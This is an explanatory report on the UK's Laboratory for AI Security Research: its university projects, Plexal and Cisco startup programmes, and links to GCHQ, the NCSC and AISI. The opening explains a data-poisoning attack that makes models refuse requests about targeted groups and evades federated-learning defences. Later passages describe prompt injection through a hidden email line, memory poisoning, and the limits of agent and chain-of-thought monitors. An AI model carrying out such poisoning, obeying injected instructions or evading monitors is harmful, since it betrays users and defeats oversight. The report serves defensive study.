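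The researchers fine-tuned several models with 7 billion to 13 billion weights on 10,000 examples. Of these, 8,500 were ordinary instructions, 300 were genuine safety training and 1,200 came from the attack. They used an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can download and attach to a finished model. The attack targeted men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. On average, the poisoned models refused 88% to 91% of requests about these targets, depending on the model, and about 2% of other requests.

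Fewer poisoned examples also worked, though less well. When 200 of the 10,000 training examples (2%) were poisoned, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights refused 68% of requests about the targets. That number is similar to the 250 documents in the Turing's joint study, but it is a far larger share of the training data. Al Mamun and colleagues explain that a group of people comes up in many contexts, so the attacker has to cover many of those contexts.

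They also included matching questions about other groups, with helpful answers, so that the model learned to refuse because of the group and not the question. Clarke and colleagues later found that this kind of contrast could bring out a weak backdoor.

They measured the harm as the gap between the rates at which different groups get a favourable response. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions about one group and 70 of 100 about another, the gap is 25 percentage points. With 1% of the data poisoned, a medical chatbot showed a gap of 23 points against the targeted ethnic group. A system that summarised and selected CVs showed a gap of 27 points against graduates of the targeted university.

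Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusals are cheap to teach because a safety-trained model already knows how to refuse. They measure the cost with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a model's behaviour has not changed and grows as it moves away from the original. If a model refuses a certain question with probability *p* and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability *α*, the smallest possible cost is:

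cost = *α* ln(*α*/*p*) + (1 − *α*) ln((1 − *α*)/(1 − *p*))

If a model refuses 1% of the time and an attacker wants it to refuse 90% of the time, the KL divergence of the attacked output distribution from the original is 0.9 × ln 90 + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99), or about 3.8 nats. If the attacker instead wants 90% of answers to be of a type that the model gives only once in 10,000 times, the divergence is at least 8.0 nats, and it can be higher because the attacker may also have to change the wording within that type of answer.

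The researchers tested the idea by training a model on the same 100 questions twice, once to refuse them and once to give unfamiliar answers. Refusal needed smaller changes to the weights. Their formal statement is slightly too broad, however, because it applies whenever the new answers need any change of wording, even if the model was already likely to give that type of answer. A model that already gave such answers 90% of the time would need hardly any change.

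Small changes are also hard to spot. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by sending updates to a central server while keeping their data private. With one malicious participant in ten, the shared model refused 59% of requests about the targets. With two malicious participants, it refused at least 91% of requests about the Democratic Party under each of four defences designed to ignore or remove suspicious updates. In a comparison using one of those defences, the poisoned updates were closer to the previous shared model than the honest ones were, so a filter that looks for outliers would be more likely to reject the honest participants.

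The attack may be weaker in practice than these figures suggest. The tests used fairly small models, and further training on clean data reduced the unwanted refusals without removing them. A developer could also manually check the few hundred refusals that safety training normally needs. The simplest defence might be to ask the finished model the same questions about many groups and compare the answers, since the bias has to be large to matter.

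The connection with LASR is uncertain. LASR's *GCSCC hosts AI Cybersecurity Conference in Oxford* (2025) describes the side events as showcasing LASR projects, which would make this a LASR project. But GCSCC also mentions researchers from partner institutions "across Oxford and beyond", who may have presented work funded by others.

### Proving what a model will do

Miller's other line of research was formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove how a model behaves for every input in a range. Testing checks the outputs for only some inputs. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) points out that testing can find failures but cannot guarantee that there are none.

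A very small model can show how this works. Suppose a car calculates a braking score from two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, and brakes if the score is above zero:

score = max(0, *a* − *b*) − 0.5

max(0, *x*) leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Many neural networks consist largely of such steps, with weighted sums in between. The sensors read 1.0 and 0.2, but each may be wrong by up to 0.1, so *a* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The engineers want to know whether any combination of errors could stop the car from braking.

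The difference *a* − *b* is smallest when *a* is at its lowest and *b* at its highest, which gives 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. It is largest at 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0. Both are positive, so the max step changes nothing. Subtracting 0.5 leaves a score between 0.1 and 0.5, which is never negative, so the car always brakes. These subtractions prove this for all of the infinitely many possible readings, whereas a million random tests would only have suggested it.

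The method becomes less precise as the network grows, because it doesn't track how the numbers inside the network are related. Suppose the model has another step, and the score is now max(0, *a* − *b*) − max(0, *a* − *b* − 0.2). For the same readings, the first term lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. Treating the terms separately, the engineers would conclude that the score lies between 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the car might not brake. In fact the second term is always 0.2 less than the first, so the score is always 0.2 and the car is safe, but the method cannot prove it. In a network with dozens of layers, these errors can build up until the calculated range is too wide to be useful.

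An exact method avoids false alarms by considering the positive and negative cases of each max step separately. The first braking model needed only one case, because *a* − *b* could not be negative. If 50 steps could go either way, there may be 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 million billion, which would take a computer more than 35 years to check at a million a second. Good verification software is much faster because it rules out large groups of combinations at once, but a large model can have millions of such steps.

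With language models, it is also difficult to state what to prove. A proof can show that a score stays above zero for a range of numerical inputs, but "the assistant never reveals confidential information" is not a precise condition on a number, and "every email that means the same as this one" is not a range of numbers. Even for a car's camera, a proof might cover every image that differs from a given photograph by a slight change in brightness, but it would give no assurance about a different pedestrian on a different street.

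Miller spoke of verifying systems of AI models, which is even harder than verifying a single model. In a car, one model may identify objects and another may use that information to choose the speed. The range of possible outputs from the first model then becomes the range of inputs to the second, so any looseness in the first proof carries over to the second.

One way to make verification easier is to plan for it during training. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) at Maynooth University in Ireland trained a self-driving network on their own dataset, using a method that turns logical rules into penalties (*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*). For the rule that the braking score must not be negative, the penalty could be zero when the score meets the rule and grow as the score falls below zero, so that training pushes the network towards following the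 rule. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rule, so the researchers also needed separate software to check the finished network.

No publicly available result from Belfast's verification or malware research appears to credit LASR. Of the two, the verification work is better suited to the Turing's preference for theory.

### Lancaster and the universities without names

In May 2025, McFadden credited LASR with research at eight universities besides Oxford, but named only Queen's and Lancaster. LASR describes the work of Oxford and Queen's on its partner page but does not mention Lancaster, and there is no public description of Lancaster's project. Lancaster did review 9,100 publications on AI security, but for DSIT rather than LASR. The other six universities probably won short projects through the Turing's 2024 call, and neither ministers nor LASR appear to have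 named them.

The partner page invites any British university active in AI security to get in touch, and says the Turing will also work with academics in "close allied nations", whereas the 2024 call excluded foreign universities. Some AI security research already crosses borders, such as a Belfast researcher's work with colleagues in California, but LASR has not announced a foreign university as a partner.

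## Plexal's programmes for companies and the partnership with Cisco

Plexal brings companies into LASR and helps turn research into commercial products. Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security* describes this role as a "front door for industry". Plexal asks firms that are adopting AI what security problems they have run into, then looks for small companies that might solve them. It had already run similar government programmes for young cyber security companies, including LORCA, NCSC For Startups and Cyber Runway.

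By early 2025 Plexal had opened the LASR Hub, a shared workspace at its Stratford offices. Companies on the later programmes could use desks there for free, and other people could apply for day passes. Plexal has since run three programmes for small British companies, each lasting six to ten weeks.

### LASR Validate

Applications for the first programme, LASR Validate, opened on 30 December 2024 and closed on 25 February 2025, according to LASR (2024). The six-week programme probably began soon afterwards, since Plexal's *LASR Validate begins* refers to February's AI Action Summit in Paris as recent.

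The programme's stated aim was "industry validation", which means finding out whether banks, telecoms companies and defence organisations had a problem that the products would solve, rather than testing whether the products resisted attack. The companies learned about those sectors, met one another and could propose a proof of concept, a small trial to show that an idea can work. Neither Plexal nor LASR has published how many companies applied, how Plexal chose the six, or whether any trial went ahead.

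| Company | What it offers, by its own account | Main link to AI security |
|---|---|---|
| Aeris-UK | SATORI, a simulation tool that looks for weaknesses in systems and measures risk | Not specific to AI |
| eCora | A container that lets software run safely on computers its owner does not trust | Theft of a model or its data |
| Fendr | Tools that monitor the data staff put into AI systems | Leaks of code and other sensitive data |
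| Fuzzy Labs | Open-source tools and engineering help for putting models into service | Security during deployment |
| Pytilia | Software that learns from analysts' decisions to filter out false alarms | Makes AI alerts more useful |
| Syncrosis | Helios Matrix, which combines intelligence systems and screens their inputs | Prompt injection and poisoned queries |

Plexal evidently interpreted AI security broadly. Pytilia's product, for example, saves analysts time but could create a new vulnerability. An attacker could trigger the same harmless alert every day until the analysts' rejections trained the software to hide it, then carry out a real attack that looks the same. The spammer who marked his own adverts "not junk" used the same trick.

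eCora's product deals with a gap that ordinary encryption leaves. A company can encrypt its model's weights while they sit on a disk or travel across a network, but a normal processor has to decrypt them to use them. At that point, anyone who controls the computer can copy them from its memory. The risk is greatest for a company that runs its model on a rented server or inside a device it has sold.

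eCora uses confidential computing, which moves the protection into the processor. The chip encrypts whatever the protected program keeps in memory, using a key that stays inside the chip, so the computer's administrator sees only scrambled data. The model's owner also needs proof that the right program is running on a genuine chip. The usual method, called attestation, works like this:

1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, a short number that changes if anybody alters the program.
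2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.
4. If they match, the owner sends the key that unlocks the weights.

If a thief had altered the program to save a copy of the weights, the fingerprint would be wrong and the owner would not send the key. eCora claims that neither users nor hackers can see inside its container. No independent test of this claim appears to be public, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from earlier hardware of this kind.

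Even a perfect container would not stop prompt injection, because the malicious instructions arrive as ordinary input. It could also make backdoors harder to find. If the travel agency received its translation model in a sealed container, the agency could not examine the weights.

There is little public evidence of what the six companies gained. Matt Squire, co-founder of Fuzzy Labs, said in an interview for Plexal's *Fuzzy Labs* that he valued the exposure to "problem spaces that we wouldn't otherwise have access to". He mentioned no test, contract or customer that followed. Fuzzy Labs then had a stand at the CyberUK conference in May 2025, where it met the head of Singapore's cyber security agency, according to Plexal's *CyberUK 2025* (2025). Ten other companies from the North West that had not taken part in Validate had stands in the same area, so the stands were not reserved for the programme's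 participants.

### The agentic AI call

The second programme, supported by Cisco, was about agentic AI. Its published dates conflict. Cisco's *Building Trustworthy AI* (2025) gave an application deadline of 9 July 2025 and an August start. Plexal described a ten-week programme from late August to the end of October. LASR gives a deadline of 15 September on the programme's own page, but 1 March 2026 in its list of past opportunities.

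Cisco's and Plexal's dates are consistent, and both companies published them while recruiting applicants. A September deadline would have fallen about three weeks after the programme began. The March deadline cannot be right, because LASR describes the programme as delivered in 2025.

On 6 August Plexal held a joint event with OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security. Plexal's notice for the event, *LASR x OWASP*, still advertised an overview of the call, which it described as a "new programme". Plexal may have been accepting late applications or simply publicising a programme that was about to start. Either way, the programme most likely ran from late August to about the end of October 2025.

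The call set out three problems. The first was how agents from different organisations can find and trust one another. LASR wanted the "DNS and HTTPS of agents". DNS finds a website's address from its name, while HTTPS lets a browser check that it has reached the real site and encrypts the data sent between them.

Suppose the office assistant that reads its owner's email also has to book a room through a hotel's booking agent. An attacker could register an agent with a nearly identical name, or change the hotel's entry in the directory. To prevent this, a trusted registrar could check the hotel's identity and issue a certificate that links its name to a public key. The assistant would then send the booking agent a new random number, the agent would sign it with the matching private key, and the assistant would check the signature with the public key. An impostor without the private key could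 not sign the number, and could not reuse an old signature because the number is different each time.

A valid signature proves who runs the agent, but not that the agent is behaving properly. If an attacker hijacked the hotel's real agent through prompt injection, the agent's messages would still carry valid signatures. LASR therefore asked for resistance to abuse as well as cryptographic checks. It also mentioned memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in the notes an agent keeps between tasks.

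The second problem was protecting data when an agent looks up company documents before it answers. An AI office assistant with access to every file might tell a junior clerk what the managers earn. The safest solution is to check the clerk's permissions before the assistant reads anything, since the clerk might get the model to reveal a salary file it has already read. Permission checks do not help if somebody has planted false material in a document the clerk is allowed to see, so LASR also wanted ways to confirm that the retrieved information was accurate.

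The third problem was hardening the infrastructure that developers use to build and run agents, such as the stores that hold agents' memories and the systems that deliver updates. LASR explicitly excluded the agents' own behaviour from this problem. An attacker who controls the update system can replace a well-behaved agent with a malicious one.

LASR promised the companies funding, mentoring and a secure testbed, but neither it nor its partners appear to have named any of them. In December 2025 Saj Huq, Plexal's chief commercial officer, referred only to "a group of novel companies". Outsiders therefore cannot examine any product from the programme or tell which of the three problems the companies worked on.

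### The supply chain call

The second call with Cisco was better documented. LASR's *Plexal and Cisco call on UK SMEs to secure AI supply chain* (2025) dates it to 1 December 2025. Companies originally had until noon on 17 December to apply, but Plexal moved the deadline to 5 January 2026, possibly to attract more or better applications or to allow for Christmas. According to LASR's *AI Supply Chain Security*, the programme was due to run for eight weeks, from 23 February to 17 April.

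Applicants needed a British headquarters, a relevant project, a plan for spending the grant and time to attend in person. The published rules did not require evidence that an existing product worked. LASR offered a test harness (software that runs a product against a set of test cases) and a final day of demonstrations to Cisco and LASR. LASR did not publish the size of the grants.

All three problem areas concerned critical national infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply:

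- **AI on devices in the field.** Sensors, drones and buoys have little computing power and are hard to update, and an attacker may be able to pick one up and take it apart. One suggested project was a system that could update a model remotely and restore the old version if something went wrong.
- **The origin of AI components.** LASR wanted formal methods to show "with certainty" that one model came from another. This is close to the Turing's 2024 question about a model's family tree.
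- **Integrity over a model's life.** Companies could test whether a model for running a power grid failed safely, or watch for changes in its behaviour after installation.

For the second area, LASR suggested borrowing from the car industry, where a component can reject software that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature. A water company's sensors could reject unsigned models in the same way. LASR left out standards for AI bills of materials because it thought they already had enough support. This was sensible, since GCSCC was already studying them at Oxford.

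Plexal introduced the three companies it chose in *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups*. Mind Foundry, a University of Oxford spin-out, turns sensor data into information for defence and security organisations. Its published description doesn't mention protecting a supply chain, so it may have joined because it builds the kind of AI that runs on devices in the field. Tikos Technologies analyses a model's internals and traces its activations to detect vulnerabilities, false statements and misuse. The Turing had asked about this approach in 2024, and Tikos also faces the difficulty of choosing which activations to watch.

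Secure Agentics would have suited the previous call at least as well. Its product, Adrian, monitors AI agents while they work and intervenes if one seems to have gone wrong. Deep Tech Week's directory entry, *Secure Agentics (UK)*, mentions analysis of an agent's behaviour and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes out.

The hidden line that told the office assistant to forward invoices shows why this could work. A filter on incoming email would have to identify that line as an attack, whereas a monitor like Adrian only has to detect that forwarding invoices is not part of summarising email and stop the assistant before it sends them.

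Such a monitor has to be very accurate, because agents take many steps. Suppose it checks each step and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless 50-step task is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and staff would soon switch it off. To interrupt fewer than 5% of these tasks, it could wrongly flag no more than one harmless step in a thousand. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the interruptions but let more attacks through.

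Chain of thought is a useful but unreliable warning sign, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its decision. If the monitor is a language model, an attacker can also try to give it instructions. Secure Agentics has not published error rates that would show how well Adrian handles these problems.

Deep Tech Week lists an early investment round for the company with backing from Silicon Valley, but gives no date or amount, and nothing connects the investment to LASR. The entry describes banks, government and infrastructure operators as the intended market but doesn't name a customer. None of the nine companies Plexal has named appears to have a contract or public-sector customer on record that resulted from LASR.

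### Later programmes and the end of LASR Connect

LASR announced that a group of its companies would attend CyberUK in Glasgow from 21 to 23 April 2026, a few days after the supply chain programme was due to end. Plexal does not appear to have announced a fourth programme since.

LASR's list of opportunities shows a supply chain call as live from 14 March to 16 July 2026, but this is more likely to be the winter call with the wrong dates than a new programme. If the dates were right, LASR would have started looking for a second group on the same subject while the first was halfway through its eight weeks. The opening date was a Saturday, the list's entries match LASR's three research areas one for one, and the agentic entry has an impossible deadline. The list also shows a closed call on AI infrastructure, for which no rules or companies appear to be public.

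By mid-2026 LASR had also closed its online community, LASR Connect, and kept the portal for its "current LASR cohort". It gave no reason. Members had been able to share ideas, receive a newsletter and ask to use the Stratford workspace, according to LASR's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security*. Plexal had reviewed applications, but members had not needed a place on a programme. Companies that Plexal has not selected can now follow LASR through its website and mailing list or contact it by email.

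### What Cisco agreed to do

McFadden announced Cisco as LASR's first technology partner at CyberUK in May 2025. He said Cisco would work with GCHQ, the NCSC and others to expand LASR's research capacity, run challenges across the UK, and build a demonstrator in the North West of England. The partners do not appear to have published their agreement. Cisco's own announcement, *Strengthening AI Security*, was more general. It offered expertise and collaboration with government, universities and small companies, but did not mention the demonstrator.

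Cisco has kept the promise about challenges by supporting the two calls, and has also supplied mentors and technical advice. No public result of the work with GCHQ and the NCSC shows what either agency did. The work may be secret, or there may have been little of it.

Cisco has helped fund the work and has also influenced the problems that companies work on. According to the agentic call, its first problem drew on Cisco's Internet of Agents initiative. Cisco has relevant knowledge, because it makes much of the equipment that connects computer networks. But a public programme was asking small British companies to help with something Cisco was already trying to build. Cisco also lists "investment alignment" among its contributions and sees the finished work at the demonstration day. A small company may welcome Cisco's involvement, because Cisco could become its customer or investor, but Cisco's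 interests and the government's will not always match.

The most substantial public output is a white paper, *AI Supply Chain Security: From Visibility to Action*, which Cisco produced with Plexal and government partners. It acknowledges LASR's support, and Dunne (2026) describes it in *Securing the Future* as the result of a year's collaboration. Dunne, who runs Cisco's UK defence and national security business, argues that a list of an AI system's components is often out of date by the time it is finished, because developers update models frequently and agents keep connecting to new tools. Organisations should therefore check their systems continuously and be able to block, isolate or replace a component that goes wrong.

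Plexal had published its supply chain paper with Oxford a month earlier. Plexal and GCSCC thought existing supply chain practices were a good foundation, while Dunne emphasises what traditional security misses. The two positions are compatible, since a company can keep its list and add monitoring. The advice to replace a failed component is harder to carry out, because it works only if the company has a second supplier ready. Dunne's conclusion also favours Cisco, which sells monitoring tools, though that doesn't make it wrong.

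In April 2026 Cisco released a free toolkit for checking whether one model descends from another, as reported in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). A model's configuration file describes its structure but does not show whether its developer copied the weights. LASR had posed the same problem to small companies four months earlier, but no public source links the toolkit to LASR.

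### The missing demonstrator

There is no public sign that anyone has built the North West demonstrator. LASR repeated the promise on its website, in the plural, as "demonstrator projects from the North West", but Dunne's account of the year's collaboration does not mention a demonstrator. Neither LASR nor Cisco has published a site, a budget or an opening date. The workspace for both calls was in London. McFadden never explained what the demonstrator would contain, so a small display at an event might have fulfilled the promise and left little public record.

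Cisco also has a newer project in northern England, separate from its work with LASR. Horton (2026), in *Cisco partners with UK Government on AI*, reported an agreement between Cisco and DSIT that runs to 2030 and supports Barnsley, in Yorkshire, as the country's first "Tech Town". The agreement is about using AI and teaching digital skills, and it includes an 18-month pilot and plans for a healthcare laboratory. The report does not mention LASR. It lists specific commitments from Cisco, such as 8,000 hours of staff volunteering over four years, but no comparable commitments are public for LASR.

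### Speed and proof

The main reason to work with small companies is speed. Oxford's doctoral students will finish in about 2028 or 2029, while a company with a working product can sell it within a month. Small companies often struggle to get a first meeting with a bank or a government department, and an official programme can arrange one. Intruder, a company that took part in the earlier NCSC For Startups programme, said that it "helped us win trust" and make connections. The NCSC published this in a guidebook promoting the programme, which was unlikely to include unhappy participants, but the benefit is believable.

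The objection is that a programme this short can show that customers are interested in a product without showing that the product is secure. If a company runs 100 attacks against its product in the test harness and stops them all, the product could still fail 3% of the time, because a product with that failure rate would pass all 100 tests about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). An attacker who made 100 similar attempts against such a product would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A real attacker would do better by studying the product and choosing attacks that the harness did not include.

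A small company gains trust by taking part in a programme that involves GCHQ's partners, and this helps it sell. The main danger is that a buyer such as a bank might assume that somebody has tested the product. Plexal has not claimed this, and it has not published what the testbed and the harness found.

Plexal's job is to turn research into products, but no public evidence shows that any of the nine companies in these programmes used research from LASR's universities. Mind Foundry came out of Oxford, but long before the laboratory existed. The programmes seem to have helped companies improve their own products, which is useful but does not put LASR's research into use.

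A published evaluation of LASR's programmes could settle some of this. Plexal also helps deliver CyberASAP, a government programme that supports academics in starting cyber security companies. DSIT's *Evaluation of CyberASAP* (2025) has separate chapters on its impact, its value for money and how it compares with similar schemes. No similar evaluation of LASR's programmes appears to be public. It is too early to judge sales from a programme that ended in April 2026, but LASR could already report how many attacks each product faced in testing and how many it stopped, without naming the companies.

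## How findings reach GCHQ, the NCSC and the rest of government

LASR's research is intended for government as well as companies. Six of its founding partners are government bodies, which could use findings in advice, policy and their own operations. The fullest public account of how findings reach them is The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), the call that probably produced most of LASR's early university projects. It covers each stage from choosing a research question to getting permission to publish.

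### From question to final report

Government agencies helped choose the research questions, some of which already had an intended use. The Turing wanted research on compressed models to show how to tailor existing guidance to phones, household devices and industrial sensors. It hoped work on the human side of AI security would eventually influence standards and possibly regulation.

The Turing expected its research teams to report often. For a six-month project, the usual requirements were:

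| Point in the project | What the team owed |
|---|---|
| Within the first month | A kick-off meeting |
| Every month | A technical update meeting |
| After two months | A written progress report |
| After six months | A final technical report, any source code, a presentation or workshop for "key stakeholders", and a closing meeting |

A team that started on 1 October 2024 owed its first written report around 1 December, less than a week after McFadden announced LASR.

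A "technical partner" from one of the organisations behind the programme joined the first and last meetings. The Turing did not name these organisations, but it listed a "UK Government partner site" as one possible meeting place, so this person was probably an official from an agency such as GCHQ, the NCSC or Dstl. Someone who takes part in the discussion learns things a report may leave out, such as which approach the team abandoned and why, and can explain the results to colleagues at the agency after the university team has moved on.

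Teams had to supply documentation and installation instructions with any software, so an agency could run a new attack detector on its own secret data without showing that data to the researchers. This may make the code more useful than the report. The university might not learn whether the detector worked, and the public almost certainly would not.

Within the Turing, staff could put extracts from the reports into papers for four boards, including the defence programme's board and the institute's trustees. The closing meeting either ended the project or settled the next steps. The agencies have not published what they did with the reports.

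The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so a report that reaches the NCSC has also reached GCHQ, but the two might want to use it differently. The NCSC would want to warn developers about a new weakness in AI models. GCHQ also collects intelligence from foreign computers, so it might prefer to keep the weakness secret and exploit it. GCHQ said in 2018 that it has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, and that it starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. No published rule appears to cover weaknesses in AI models that university researchers report.

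### Vetting and permission to publish

The research was unclassified, so nobody needed formal security clearance. The Turing could still ask researchers to fill in a form for the baseline personnel security standard, a check on identity, right to work, recent employment and criminal record. Civil servants go through the same check.

The Alan Turing Institute required researchers to get approval from its defence and security programme before publishing anything, and promised that approval "will not be unreasonably withheld".

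This gives the agencies some influence over what the public learns. The programme works closely with them, so an agency that disliked a paper could ask the programme to refuse or delay it. A formal refusal would rarely be necessary, because a researcher who hopes for a second year of funding has a reason to leave out awkward details before anybody asks. Outsiders would not know about omitted details or unwritten papers, so the published research could make AI systems look safer than the agencies know them to be.

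The promise is a partial answer, because under an English contract with that wording, whoever refuses needs a reason connected with the purpose of the agreement, and embarrassment would probably not count. Review before publication is also normal in computer security, where researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. The data poisoning study suggests that the Turing is willing to publish work that could help an attacker, although its Turing authors were institute staff, not university teams under this contract.

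The promise has gaps because the Turing set no deadline for a decision and named nobody who would hear an appeal, and applicants had to email the programme for the full contract. An agency can also easily defend national security as a reasonable ground because it can decline to explain its reasons, and a lecturer is unlikely to sue a funder over one paper.

The lack of public information about these projects probably has more to do with the list of deliverables than with the approval rule. Teams only had to give the Turing a report, and the call did not require anyone to publish it. The call's reading list includes a 2024 literature review on the security of AI, by S. Soare, marked "Available on request". Literature reviews summarise other people's papers and usually contain little that needs protecting, but nobody had put this one online.

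### One question, from guidance to standard

Monitoring of AI models is the easiest subject to follow through the system, because the agencies had published advice on it before the Turing asked its question. In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA, its American counterpart, issued guidelines for developing AI securely. They advised developers to measure a model's outputs to detect "sudden and gradual changes in behaviour affecting security", and to log its inputs so that they could investigate attacks.

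In 2024, the Turing asked what else, such as activations, defenders should record when monitoring a model to which they have full access.

In January 2025, the government announced the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules by the NCSC and DSIT. Under the code's twelfth principle, operators must keep logs and should search them for anomalies. Developers and operators should also monitor a system's internal states where they think this would help against security threats. That goes further than the passages of the 2023 guidelines that the Turing had quoted. But the code does not specify which internal states to monitor, which was the Turing's question. The Turing's projects had until 31 March to finish, so their final reports came too late for the code.

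The university projects had time to inform the standard that followed the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice. Security On Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from ‘digital divide’* reported that the code was to form the basis of a global standard from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. According to slides in NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, experts at ETSI would review the text, ETSI would publish it as a technical specification with an implementation guide, and research projects would then look for gaps. The resulting European standard, EN 304 223, appeared in 2026, long after the university projects should have finished.

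There is no public evidence that anyone used the winning projects' results in the standard. The Turing has not named those projects, so outsiders do not know whether it funded one on monitoring. A research finding could also have changed the standard without anyone noticing, because standards rarely explain where each requirement came from. The code and the standard do show that the NCSC can turn its own advice into an international rule. For LASR, the missing evidence is whether the final reports reached the people drafting those rules.

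### The missing credits

No NCSC publication from 2025 or 2026 appears to credit LASR with a finding. In May 2025, when McFadden was promoting LASR at CyberUK, the NCSC published its assessment of how AI will affect cyber threats up to 2027. The assessment referred organisations to the 2023 guidelines for advice on building AI systems.

Plexal's article *NCSC Annual Review 2025* discusses the NCSC's 2025 review of its work and quotes a passage that calls NCSC For Startups "a powerful model for public-private partnership". The article also mentions LASR, but in Plexal's own words.

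*Securing the age of AI* (Powell) includes an interview with the NCSC's technical director for the security of AI research, identified only as Kate. She describes government investment in fundamental research, both in-house and with academics, industry and international partners, to understand weaknesses "before they materialise". She does not name LASR, but her description is close to it and suggests where it might fit. Her job title shows that the NCSC has its own AI security researchers, who can read a university's report critically and turn it into advice. They could also do much of the work without LASR.

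Kate told Powell that most recent incidents described as AI supply chain attacks were ordinary software compromises, and that basic security could have prevented many of them. This supports a conclusion of the white paper by Plexal and GCSCC, Oxford's cyber security capacity centre, that existing supply chain practices are a good foundation. She was also concerned that countries have not agreed how to record and check where a model and its data came from. LASR has published more on AI supply chains than on any other subject, so this is the area where a future NCSC document is most likely to draw on its work.

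In October 2026 the NCSC also added a chapter on AI to its "problem book", a public list of research problems it wants people to work on. Researchers anywhere can read it at any time, whereas the Turing's call in 2024 was open to British universities for twelve days. If the chapter covers the same topics, a university could study what the agencies want studied without a contract with LASR or approval to publish.

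### The overlap with the AI Security Institute

In an answer to the House of Lords in January 2025, Vallance said that AISI was working with LASR and the NCSC to understand "the interplay of cybersecurity and AI security", and that DSIT was using what it learned from its partners to shape policy. He gave no example of a policy that had changed as a result.

AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* is more specific. AISI lists LASR among its partners, with the NCSC and Dstl, and works with LASR and the NCSC to identify ways in which AI-driven cyber attacks could do serious harm. The later steps depend on these scenarios. For a scenario in which a criminal gang uses a chatbot to shut down a water company, AISI would:

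1. work out which skills the model would need, such as finding a control system connected to the internet and writing code to break into it;
2. judge how much expertise the gang would need to get this help from the model;
3. test real models on those skills, with automated tasks and with experts who question the model directly;
4. look for ways to reduce the risk, for example by training models to refuse certain requests.

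By the time it published the agenda, AISI had built more than 80 automated tests of this kind. LASR contributes before all four steps, and its contribution is important because testers who start from an unrealistic scenario will measure the wrong skills. That contribution is almost impossible to see from outside, because a published test result does not show who thought of the scenario. AISI also says it cannot publish all its methods and aims because the work is sensitive.

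The clearest joint publication in this area is an article by the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC on how defenders can use AI, for example to harden their systems and detect threats. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces the article. This collaboration can be explained without LASR. The other strong candidate is the poisoning study, which Turing and AISI researchers worked on together without crediting LASR.

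AISI also has its own connections to the intelligence agencies. Its interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. AISI had about 100 employees, some of them from British intelligence, and shared much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Kate also said the NCSC works closely with AISI on models that can hack and on how well safeguards hold up. An AISI researcher with a question for GCHQ therefore has little need to go through LASR. LASR can instead offer AISI its university researchers and small companies, who study how to protect the AI that ordinary organisations use.

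### A question about the defence review

A week after LASR's launch, a member of Parliament asked whether the laboratory would be operational in time to inform the Strategic Defence Review, the government's reassessment of Britain's armed forces. Doughty replied that the programme had only just started its work and would "inform many aspects of government's work", but he did not say whether it would be ready in time for the review.

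The Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, called for much greater use of AI and autonomous systems across the armed forces and for a new command to lead on cyber and electromagnetic operations. Both recommendations make LASR's subject more important, since an army that relies on AI to pick out targets has to guard against attempts to fool it. But ministers do not appear to have credited LASR with any contribution to the review.

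LASR's research is unlikely to have contributed much to the review. The Turing's six-month university projects had until the end of March 2025 to deliver their final reports, two months before the review came out, and Oxford's doctoral students had probably not started. The agencies could have passed on early findings from the monthly meetings, and could also have advised the reviewers from their own knowledge.

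### Sharing with allies

Ministers presented LASR to NATO as something for the whole alliance. They promised cooperation with like-minded countries, starting with NATO members and the Five Eyes. TechRadar reported the invitation under the headline *UK invites allies to combat the ‘new AI arms race’*.

The countries named since then are Mongolia, Cyprus and Singapore, where GCSCC tried or presented its national checklist. None of them belongs to NATO or the Five Eyes. The GCSCC conference in Oxford also showed LASR projects to an international audience. Mongolia probably gained more from the checklist than the United States would have, but no joint LASR project with a NATO member or a Five Eyes government appears to have been publicly announced.

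*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Five Eyes agencies jointly warned in June 2026 that the most advanced AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months rather than years. It is unclear whether LASR's research contributed to the warning.

LASR's findings are quite likely shared secretly with allies, however. GCHQ routinely exchanges intelligence and technical knowledge with its Five Eyes counterparts, so it could pass a LASR report to Washington or Canberra without any announcement. Doctoral students and small companies don't benefit from that kind of exchange. They would need joint funding, shared test facilities or placements abroad, which LASR would have good reason to advertise.

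### LASR's place in 2026 policy

McFadden announced LASR in his 2024 speech and more money for it in his CyberUK speech of May 2025. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, given in Glasgow, Jarvis (2026) named the NCSC and AISI but not LASR, although LASR had announced that a group of its companies would attend. Jarvis had previously reported to Parliament on the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for the laboratory.

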